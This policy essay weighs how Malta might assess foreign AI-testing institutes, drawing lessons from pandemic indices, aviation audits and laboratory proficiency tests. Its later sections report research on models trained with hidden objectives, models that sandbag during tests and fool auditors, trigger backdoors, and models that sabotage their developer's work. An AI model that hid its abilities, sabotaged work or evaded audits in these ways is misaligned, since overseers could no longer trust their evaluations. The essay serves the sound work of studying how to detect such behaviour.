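A 2024 follow-up, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, shows how much each correction changes the result. It compared countries' index scores with their deaths in the 300 days after the first reported case, adjusting for national income. A 10 per cent higher score was associated with 3 per cent more reported deaths. After a correction for incomplete counting, it was associated with 7 per cent fewer deaths, and after a further correction for age, with 10 per cent fewer. Even the last figure is only just distinguishable from no effect.

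### Which parts of the index predicted deaths

Some parts of the index predicted deaths much better than the whole. In the study by Ledesma and colleagues, government effectiveness, a measure of how well a government makes and carries out policy, had a correlation of −0.60 with age-adjusted deaths, and so accounted for about 36 per cent of the differences between countries. The measure of emergency response operations had almost no correlation with deaths (−0.03). The wider risk category, which includes government effectiveness, was the only category that predicted deaths under all three sets of estimates.

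This helps explain the American result. The United States still had the highest overall score in 2021, but it ranked only 30th among 57 high-income countries for wider risks, and 40 of those countries had lower age-adjusted deaths. Ledesma and colleagues blame differing state strategies, federal rules that delayed early testing, and mixed public messages. The country had excellent laboratories but failed to use them quickly. NTI pointed out that the index relied on public information about national capacities, so it did not measure how well individual states carried out testing and reporting.

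The index also did not capture the advantage of having no land borders, which makes it easier to keep a virus out and has little to do with public health departments. Iceland, Australia and New Zealand had some of the lowest age-adjusted death rates of all. Among islands, the index's scores had no meaningful relationship with excess deaths, according to a briefing from PHCC, a public health centre in New Zealand.

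The scores may be a better guide to more familiar problems. In the study of 96 countries, higher JEE scores were associated with fewer deaths from other infectious diseases, though they predicted little about COVID-19. A health ministry deals with measles or tuberculosis every year, so its ordinary competence matters a great deal. A pandemic also requires decisions about schools, borders and money that the ministry doesn't control.

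### How aviation auditors score countries

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, began auditing countries' aviation regulators in 1999. Its auditors assess the regulator rather than the airlines it oversees. They examine eight "critical elements": the country's aviation law, its detailed regulations, its safety authorities, their technical staff, the guidance those staff receive, licensing, surveillance of licence holders, and the correction of safety problems.

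ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* explains how the auditors turn this into a score. From 2022 to 2024 they used a list of 790 questions and dropped any that didn't apply, such as questions about aircraft design in a country that designs none. The "effective implementation" score is the percentage of the remaining questions that they marked satisfactory. If the auditors can't get enough evidence of compliance, they mark the question unsatisfactory, so a regulator can't raise its score just by saying that it does the work.

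Each question counts equally toward a country's score, so a missing training record could lower the score as much as a failure to inspect the country's airlines. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to operational safety.

The average score was 68.67 per cent at the end of 2024, but countries scored much higher for aviation law (78.3 per cent) than for correcting safety problems (57.1 per cent). The gap was far wider in western and central Africa, at 82.6 per cent against 35.7, so a regulator's score for legislation there would be a poor guide to how well it corrects safety problems.

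Scores can also change a lot between audits. Of 89 repeat audits over ten years, 50 produced a higher score, by 21 points on average, and 39 a lower one, by 15 points on average. ICAO takes the overall improvement as a sign that its audits help. For anyone who relies on the scores, the declines matter more, because a regulator that looked sound in its last audit may have become much weaker since.

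### Whether the audits predict accidents

There is some evidence from aviation that capacity scores predict performance. A column from the Flight Safety Foundation (2007) describes an ICAO analysis in which regions with weak licensing, surveillance and correction of problems had higher accident rates. A later ICAO report, which the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, again found that audit scores correlated with accident rates. But there are only a few regions to compare, and those with weak regulators often also have poorer airports and older aircraft.

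The Middle East has not always fitted the pattern. Werfelman (2014) reported in *Measures of Safety* that the region's audited countries averaged 69.85 per cent, when the world average was 61.70. Yet in 2012 the region had 2.13 accidents per million flights, slightly more than the world's 2.06. A single year is weak evidence, because one or two accidents can reverse such a comparison.

Accidents are so rare that any score is hard to test. There were 66 accidents worldwide in 2023 and 95 in 2024, ten of the latter fatal, according to Travel News' *ICAO report shows drop in aviation safety*. Most countries therefore have no fatal accidents in a typical year, however good or bad their regulators are. Suppose two countries each have 100,000 flights a year, and one averages 2 accidents per million flights while the other averages 4. Over ten years, the first would average two accidents and the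 second four, but there is still a 27 per cent chance that the safer country would have at least as many accidents as the other.

ICAO has also compared the actual number of fatal accidents since 1975 with the number expected if the accident rate had stayed at its lowest level from before 1999. Accidents fell even as traffic grew. ICAO partly credits its audits but acknowledges that better technology and other safety measures contributed. The comparison can't separate these causes, because aircraft would probably have become safer even without audits.

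Research on individual airlines gives the idea some support. *Flying safe* (Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, 2025) studied airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016 and found that, after accounting for their finances, airlines had better safety records in countries with stricter rules and stronger law enforcement. The study did not test ICAO's scores, but it suggests the auditors are right to look at enforcement as well as legislation.

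The largest reported difference comes from a separate scheme in which the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, audits the airlines themselves. 50SkyShades' *IATA highlights safety margin of audited carriers* reports that from 2010 to 2014, registered airlines had 1.48 accidents per million flights and other airlines had 4.99. These figures come from IATA itself. Well-managed airlines may also be more likely to apply, so the audit could identify safe airlines without making them safer, though that would be enough for a passenger choosing an airline.

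An audit can show that a regulator has a documented process for approving aircraft, as the American regulator did when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX. But finding out whether the regulator's engineers understood a particular aircraft would require examining their work on it.

### How laboratories take tests

Laboratory accreditation resembles an ICAO audit in that outside assessors check a laboratory's staff, equipment, methods and records against a standard. Many accredited laboratories must also take proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends them samples whose properties it already knows.

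Suppose a water sample contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre, and the organiser treats a typical error as 1 microgram. A laboratory that reports 11 is one typical error away, which is fine. By the usual convention, a result more than two typical errors away is questionable and one three or more away is unsatisfactory, so a laboratory that reports 13.5 has to find out what went wrong. The organiser can therefore identify a laboratory that measures lead badly before anyone is poisoned.

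A clinical laboratory in Burkina Faso took tests for five years on samples set by an outside organiser, for malaria parasites among other things. *Five-Year Experience of the Groupe de Recherche Action en Santé (GRAS)* reports that the laboratory performed well throughout. The laboratory was reporting on itself, but it did not set the samples, so its claim is more credible than an ordinary self-assessment. When many laboratories examine identical samples, the results can also reveal a fault in a method that several of them share.

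A perfect result still leaves some doubt about a laboratory's ability. A laboratory that gets one sample in seven wrong would make no mistakes on a 20-sample test about 5 per cent of the time. A laboratory that is excellent at finding malaria parasites may also be poor at measuring lead.

The more serious problem is that laboratories usually know when they are being tested. According to *Blind testing in firearms*, the packaging and paperwork differ from those of ordinary cases, critics consider many of the tests too easy, and analysts may behave differently when they know someone is checking. A high score may therefore reflect a laboratory's best work rather than its usual work.

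*Crisis in Drug Testing* (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, 1985) examined 13 American laboratories that tested urine for drug treatment centres. The centres sent in prepared samples as if they came from patients. Depending on the laboratory, error rates ranged from 11 to 94 per cent on samples containing barbiturates and from 0 to 100 per cent on those containing cocaine. The researchers concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew to be tests. These results are four decades old and a poor guide to drug testing now, but analysts today have the same reason to take extra care when they recognise a test.

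Some laboratories now run blind tests on themselves. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, quality staff invent cases and submit them like real evidence, in addition to the announced tests that accreditation requires. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the staff first studied how each kind of evidence normally arrives, so that analysts would not notice the invented cases. Besides the analyst's skill, a blind case tests whether the laboratory loses the sample, mislabels it or takes too long.

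### What the better predictors have in common

Proficiency tests have a large advantage over checklists because they measure the work itself. An analyst who identifies 19 of 20 blind samples has done the job a client would pay for, while a country's published pandemic plan may or may not help later. ICAO's audits fall between the two, since the auditors ask for evidence that a regulator carries out inspections and corrects faults. No study has compared all these methods on equal terms, though, and the laboratories' performance was easier to predict because they do much the same work every day.

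Using outside assessors seems to improve predictions less than one might expect. According to Ledesma and colleagues, early studies found that countries with higher scores had more COVID-19 deaths, whether the scores came from the index, the JEE or governments' self-reports to WHO. Outside assessors can stop a government from exaggerating, but a question about published plans is no more relevant when they score the answer. They also depend on the country's cooperation. The JEE is voluntary, and countries persuaded ICAO to postpone ten of its planned activities between 2022 and 2024.

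Political will is the hardest thing to score. The index could record that the United States had laboratories and trained epidemiologists, but not whether its leaders would listen to them. The measure of government effectiveness probably predicted deaths best because it came closest to capturing political will, though an effective government can still decide not to act.

The US Federal Aviation Administration tries to judge political will directly when it assesses other countries' aviation regulators. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the agency reviews 53 countries a year and picks ten to visit based on signs of trouble such as grounded aircraft and poor inspection results. Its inspectors then meet the officials and judge whether they are serious about safety. A visit can reveal that a minister ignores the regulator, but the judgement is subjective and may be out of date after the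 next election. Blind tests, in which a laboratory manager slips a false case in among the real ones, would not help much either, because nobody can secretly test whether a president would close the borders.

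## How to assess a supplier before relying on it

Nobody can test beforehand whether a foreign president would let Malta see a result in a crisis, but Malta can learn a good deal about the institute that would produce the result. The experience of health, aviation and laboratories suggests watching a supplier do the promised work, because plans and policies are weaker evidence. An assessment along these lines might have six steps:

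1. State exactly what service the supplier promises.
2. Estimate how much work that involves, including at the busiest times.
3. Compare the work with the supplier's staff, money, computing power and access.
4. Run a trial in which the organiser already knows the right answers.
5. Look for signs that the supplier can report unwelcome findings and will still exist in a few years.
6. Find out whether the people who need the results act on them.

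This procedure is a construction from the evidence, not an established method.

### The service and the demand for it

The institute might promise Malta that, within two weeks of receiving a new frontier model, it will determine whether the model can take over a small company's network and send the Maltese government its finding. Malta could easily check whether the institute met the deadline, but it could check the quality of the testing only if the promise also set limits on errors, for example that the institute will find at least 80 per cent of serious flaws and wrongly flag no more than 10 per cent of sound models.

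Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* recommends that anyone buying an AI assessment ask what the assessor examines, against which requirements, who does the work, and what others will recognise the certificate for. A certificate for good risk management, for instance, doesn't show that a chatbot refuses to write phishing messages.

The promise should also specify the test conditions. Otherwise two institutes could set different time limits, reach opposite findings about the same model and both keep their promise. According to the AI Security Institute, the Network's guidance covers how evaluators run a model and how they score its answers, so that others can compare results.

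The workload depends on how many models arrive and how long each takes to test. For example, if 30 models arrive each year and each takes 24 person-weeks to test, the total is 720 person-weeks a year. If each person has 40 weeks a year for testing, after holidays and training, the work requires 18 people.

Eighteen people would have no time to spare, so a delay to one test would delay every test after it. If the institute wants its testers to be occupied only 70 per cent of the time, it needs about 26. If developers released four models in one week, the 96 person-weeks of testing would take those 26 people 3.7 weeks. Finishing in two weeks would require 48 people.

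| Situation | Work | Testers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year, testers always busy | 720 person-weeks a year | 18 |
| Ordinary year, testers 70 per cent occupied | 720 person-weeks a year | 26 |
| The same, plus four retests of each model after updates, at 3 person-weeks each | 1,080 person-weeks a year | 39 |
| Four releases in one week, two-week deadline | 96 person-weeks in two weeks | 48 |

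In an ordinary year without retests, 48 testers would be busy less than 40 per cent of the time, so few governments would pay for that many. An institute with 26 could borrow 22 more from its partners at busy times, if the borrowed testers had the right security clearances and knew its tools. Otherwise it would have to shorten the tests, because in two weeks 26 people can spend only 13 person-weeks on each of the four models, just over half the usual amount. Malta should ask in advance which parts of the test the institute would drop.

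Extra people also help only up to a point, because they can't shorten an attack that takes an agent a day to complete, and a developer may limit how much the testers can use an unreleased model.

Thirty models a year is a demanding assumption, because UK AISI tested a little over 30 in roughly its first two and a half years, or about 12 a year.

### Comparing resources with the work

A supplier's total headcount can overstate how many people it has to test models, because many of its staff may do research, write software or deal with ministers. Malta should ask how many people could start testing a new model next week. It should also ask to see the terms of the supplier's access to models: which models are covered, how long before release access begins, whether testers can switch off the safeguards, and who can end the access.

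If each specialist tester costs $300,000 a year, a team of 26 costs $7.8 million and a team of 48 costs $14.4 million. The American centre's $10 million budget would cover the smaller team, but not the larger one, and leave $2.2 million for computing power and everything else. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre, then called CAISI, received the same amount in each of the two previous years. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill to give it $20 million, believes it will eventually need about $100 million.

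More money doesn't immediately produce more testers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that these experts could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants the centre to attract talented people for "tours of duty". That might make recruitment easier, but an institute whose testers stay for two years has to replace half of them every year. If each newcomer needs three months to become useful, a team of 26 does the work of about 23 fully trained testers.

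### Trials with planted flaws

In a planted-flaw trial, an organiser prepares some models with hidden faults and some without, and the supplier has to tell them apart. This is AI's closest equivalent to the proficiency tests that laboratories take.

A supplier that finds 16 of 20 planted flaws has a detection rate of 80 per cent, but a sample of 20 is too small to measure it precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 58 to 92 per cent, so the supplier might miss two flaws in five or only one in twelve. If it found 80 of 100, the interval would narrow to between 71 and 87 per cent.

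The organiser also has to count false alarms, because a supplier that flagged every model would find all 20 flaws. Suppose the supplier wrongly flags 6 of 20 sound models, and that one real model in 20 has a serious flaw. Among 100 real models, it would correctly flag four of the five flawed ones and wrongly flag 28 or 29 of the 95 sound ones. Only about one warning in eight would be right, so ministers would soon start ignoring the warnings.

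Anthropic ran a trial of this kind in 2025. It trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The fourth could only question the model, while the others could also study its internal workings and training data. A trial for Malta should therefore give the supplier the same access it will have in its real work, or the score will be too high.

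AI agents have done worse than the human teams. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that a single agent solved the same puzzle 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions, and that agents tended to fixate on their early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

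AuditBench extends the idea to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as constant flattery or a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model and was allowed ten guesses at the behaviour, succeeding if any was right. Even with this generous rule, it succeeded in only 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary conversation, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool.

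The results varied with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Some models had learned it from documents describing it, others from examples of it, and some had stricter training against confessing. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22 per cent on the hardest. An organiser could therefore make a supplier look good or bad by choosing a particular method. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend using several, since nobody knows which produces flaws most like those of future models. They also warn that planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise naturally.

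The experiment also gives a reason not to judge a supplier by its equipment. In two-thirds of the attempts where the agent had one potentially useful tool, it never used that tool. Human testers may use their tools more sensibly, but a list of an institute's software doesn't show that they do.

Testers can fail badly when someone is trying to fool them. In a trial by UK AISI, the research non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic, one team trained five models, some of which hid their true abilities during tests, and another team had to identify those. After 160 person-hours, the testers had classified only one of the five correctly (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). They wrongly flagged all three models that were not hiding anything, which the first team had given odd habits to confuse them. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two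 right, slightly below the average of 2.5 they could expect from tossing a coin for each model.

The testers had an average of 48 hours per model, far less than the 24 person-weeks in the staffing example, so a full test might have gone better. Five models are also too few to estimate an error rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the trial is a good reason not to assume that a skilled institute would notice a model hiding its abilities.

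The largest trials took place in TrojAI, a programme of the American intelligence research agency IARPA, and tested detection software rather than human testers. NIST and its partners built 19,264 models, about half of which had a hidden flaw that a particular trigger would set off. Contractors received some of the models to learn from. NIST kept others secret and ran the contractors' software on them itself, on machines with no internet connection. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes false alarms as a major problem throughout, because the software often mistook a badly trained model for a sabotaged one.

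The programme also found that models can develop similar weaknesses by themselves, for instance by learning to associate cows with grass. This makes any trial harder to score, because a supplier that flags a supposedly sound model may have found a real fault the organiser didn't know about.

### Designing a trial for Malta

Malta couldn't build its own flawed models, but the Network or a developer could. The organiser would have to keep these models secret, because testers could practise on published ones such as AuditBench's. It would also need new models for each trial of human testers, because they can't retake a test once they know the answers.

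Time is a bigger obstacle, because testing 20 flawed models and 20 sound ones at 24 person-weeks each would take 960 person-weeks, more than the institute's whole workload for the year. If the testers spent only two person-weeks on each model, 26 people could finish in about three weeks, but the result would measure how well they test models in a hurry.

It would be cheaper to slip a few flawed models in among the ordinary ones, as the Houston laboratory does with invented cases. The institute's director and a developer would have to agree to this in advance, without telling the testers. But at four flawed models a year, it would take five years to collect 20 results, and the first would be out of date by then.

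Some flaws appear only in particular circumstances. Anthropic has trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company by deleting data, breaking code or giving unhelpful answers. They do this when Anthropic's staff use them and generally behave normally otherwise. An outside institute that couldn't reproduce those conditions might find nothing wrong, even with good testers. For Malta, the equivalent would be a flaw that appears only in Maltese, so the trial should include a few such flaws.

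### Signs of independence and continuity

An institute can find a flaw and still be unable to report it. Malta can't observe political pressure directly, but it can look for arrangements that make pressure harder to apply:

- **Multi-year funding.** An institute that has to ask for money every year may hesitate to embarrass the people who grant it.
- **Protected leadership.** A director with a fixed term, whom ministers can dismiss only for stated reasons, can better afford to disagree with them.
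- **A duty to publish.** A law or contract that sets a deadline for releasing findings makes any silence conspicuous.
- **Adverse findings about domestic firms.** An institute that has already criticised its own country's companies has shown that it can.

The last sign is the most convincing because it is something the institute has done, while the others are only rules. But if an institute published serious faults in nine of ten foreign models and one of ten domestic ones, it might be biased, or the domestic models might be better. Another laboratory could retest a few of each to find out. An institute may also publish little criticism of domestic developers because there are few of them.

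Malta needs separate evidence that the service will continue, because even an honest institute can lose its budget. It could ask for a year's notice before the service ends, and for a copy of the methods and software behind each test. A refusal would itself be useful evidence. Malta should also find out whether the supplier's own government depends on the service.

### Whether users accept the results

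A good test is wasted if the officials who receive the results don't trust or understand them. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government's ISED advises evaluators to give enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results.

Malta could run a small experiment to test whether the institute's reports are clear enough to use. The institute would write reports on ten models and privately record whether it considers each safe enough for public use. Maltese officials would read the reports and make their own decisions. If they agreed with the institute about nine models, the reports would be clear enough. If they agreed about only five, better testing wouldn't help until the writing improved.

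Interest from other governments is weaker evidence. In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries were keen to learn from UK AISI after it tested Mythos, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). But she was promoting her own department's institute, and wanting to learn from a tester is different from relying on it. It would be stronger evidence if a government had delayed a purchase because of the institute's findings, especially a purchase it was keen to make.

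### Combining the results

Averaging the scores from these steps could be badly misleading, because a high score for money could offset a low score for access. The table compares two invented suppliers, scored from 1 to 5.

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | 1 | 3 |
| Staff | 5 | 3 |
| Money and computing power | 5 | 3 |
| Accuracy in trials | 4 | 3 |
| Independence | 4 | 3 |
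| Continuity | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 3 |

Supplier A has the better average but can't test unreleased models, because it can't get access to them. If Malta requires at least 3 on every line, only Supplier B qualifies. The weakest-link rule applies here too, because a testing service fails if any necessary part is missing.

The minimums should depend on the service. A supplier that tests only public models for phishing needs no special access, so Supplier A might be the better choice for that service. Malta should also set the minimums before it sees any scores, because a minister who prefers one supplier will be tempted to lower whichever minimum that supplier misses. If no supplier qualifies, Malta can ask for a more modest service or pay to fix the weakest part.

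### The American centre and UK AISI as an illustration

The table uses as its example the promise described earlier, to test an unreleased model for cyberattacks within two weeks and send Malta the finding. Neither institute has made this promise, so the table shows only how an assessment might begin.

| | American centre | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Good, through agreements with American developers | Restored in October 2026, but others can withdraw it |
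| Testers for a busy fortnight | Number unknown; 48 would cost more than its budget | Over 100 technical staff; number available for testing unknown |
| Accuracy | Unknown | Unknown; poor result in one small, difficult trial |
| Independence | Doubtful, because of White House involvement | Publishes regularly, but is moving closer to the prime minister |
| Continuity | No permanent director in November; next year's budget unsettled | New money announced; depends on foreign developers |
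| Results sent to Malta | No promise, and publication has halted | No promise, but publishes much of its work |
| Acceptance by users | Its guidance is influential; use of its results unknown | Foreign interest reported; number of governments relying on it unknown |

The American centre would fail this assessment even if its testers were excellent, because Malta has no assurance of seeing what they find. Its budget is also uncertain, because the stopgap law that funds the US government expires on 11 December and Congress is still negotiating the budgets of science agencies, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The centre's best-known published evaluations concern Chinese models, so they don't show whether it would publish damaging findings about an American one.

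UK AISI has a better record of reporting faults. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and that it released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. It also put its name to the trial in which testers did worse than chance, which is a good sign of honesty. But Britain has few large AI companies, so the institute has rarely had to criticise a domestic one. Pressure is more likely to come from foreign developers, which could respond to criticism by refusing it access.

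The institute's finances look fairly secure. Its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised another £120 million in October. At the current spending rate, the £120 million would last nearly two years.

Access to models remains the institute's weak point. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* describes weeks of talks with the US government and developers to keep its early access to the most powerful ones. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name all the models, so outsiders can't tell whether they included Mythos 5.1. Narayan also admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the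 permanence of any outcome", quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

If UK AISI's service covered only models already on sale, it would no longer depend on early access. The main thing missing would be a measured error rate, which a trial with deliberately planted flaws could provide.

### Rules that already qualify AI auditors

Some governments have begun to decide who may call themselves an AI auditor. According to CIO Dive, in September 2026 California's governor signed SB 813, which governs how independent organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors.

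The register must open by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may offer, sell or carry out an audit covered by the law without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the main duties. Auditors must give the state information about themselves, pay a fee, and give each client a signed report. They can't punish employees for whistleblowing, seek a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company in which they have an interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

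Legislators weakened the independence rules before they passed the bill. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Under the final version, an auditor could apply for a job with the company the day after finishing the audit. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules if they meet certain conditions, because the state's accountancy board already supervises them.

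Malta will be able to use the register to check who an auditor is and whether the state has removed it for misconduct. The register won't show whether the auditor is competent, because the state's summary of the law mentions no test of skill. An auditor that found none of 20 planted flaws could apparently register, as long as it was honest about its clients. That could change, since MLex (2026) describes the two laws as a first step towards further audit requirements.

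The EU examines more closely how auditors work. Under the AI Act, some high-risk systems need an assessment by a "notified body", an organisation that a government has designated. Neither the British Standards Institution (BSI) nor the German testing company DEKRA had announced a designation when Biometric Update reported on them in October, although the Dutch accreditation council had already accredited DEKRA to assess certain biometric systems. The EU has postponed the relevant requirements until December 2027.

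BSI has also begun to test finished chatbots for accuracy and toxic language. Such a test could suit a Maltese ministry better than a test of the underlying model, because it covers the instructions and documents the ministry added. But a chatbot could give accurate, polite answers about benefits and still help a criminal with phishing.

### Gaming, ageing and withdrawal

Suppliers that know how Malta will judge them can raise their scores without improving their service. An institute could reclassify its researchers as testers, or publish dozens of trivial findings to look open. Planted-flaw trials are harder to game if the organiser keeps the models secret and changes how it plants the flaws. A supplier could still put its best people on the trial and leave ordinary work to beginners, which is another reason to hide some flawed models among those it tests in its ordinary work.

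Good scores also go out of date. The TrojAI programme began in 2020 with models that classify images, and methods that worked on images needed a lot of adaptation before they worked on text. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models have made traditional detection methods obsolete, yet fewer than 200 of the programme's 19,264 models were large language models. A supplier's score for finding flaws in chatbots may therefore be a poor guide to how it would do with agents.

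Malta could let each score expire after, say, a year, and cancel it earlier if many of the testers left or developers released a very different kind of model. Frequent trials would cost money and take testers away from real work. At two person-weeks for each of 40 models, an annual trial would use 80 person-weeks, about a ninth of the 720 in the staffing example. That seems reasonable for a service on which several countries depend, though it would be too much for Malta alone.

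A trial cannot protect Malta from a supplier that later loses the will or permission to help. An assessment of UK AISI's access to models could have come out well in August 2026, badly in September and well again in October, although its testers were no less skilled in September. If Malta put the chance of losing the service at 10 per cent each year, the chance of losing it at least once in five years would be 41 per cent. Malta would then be wise to assess a second supplier before it needed one, and to keep a few people in the country who can run open tools on the models its residents already use.
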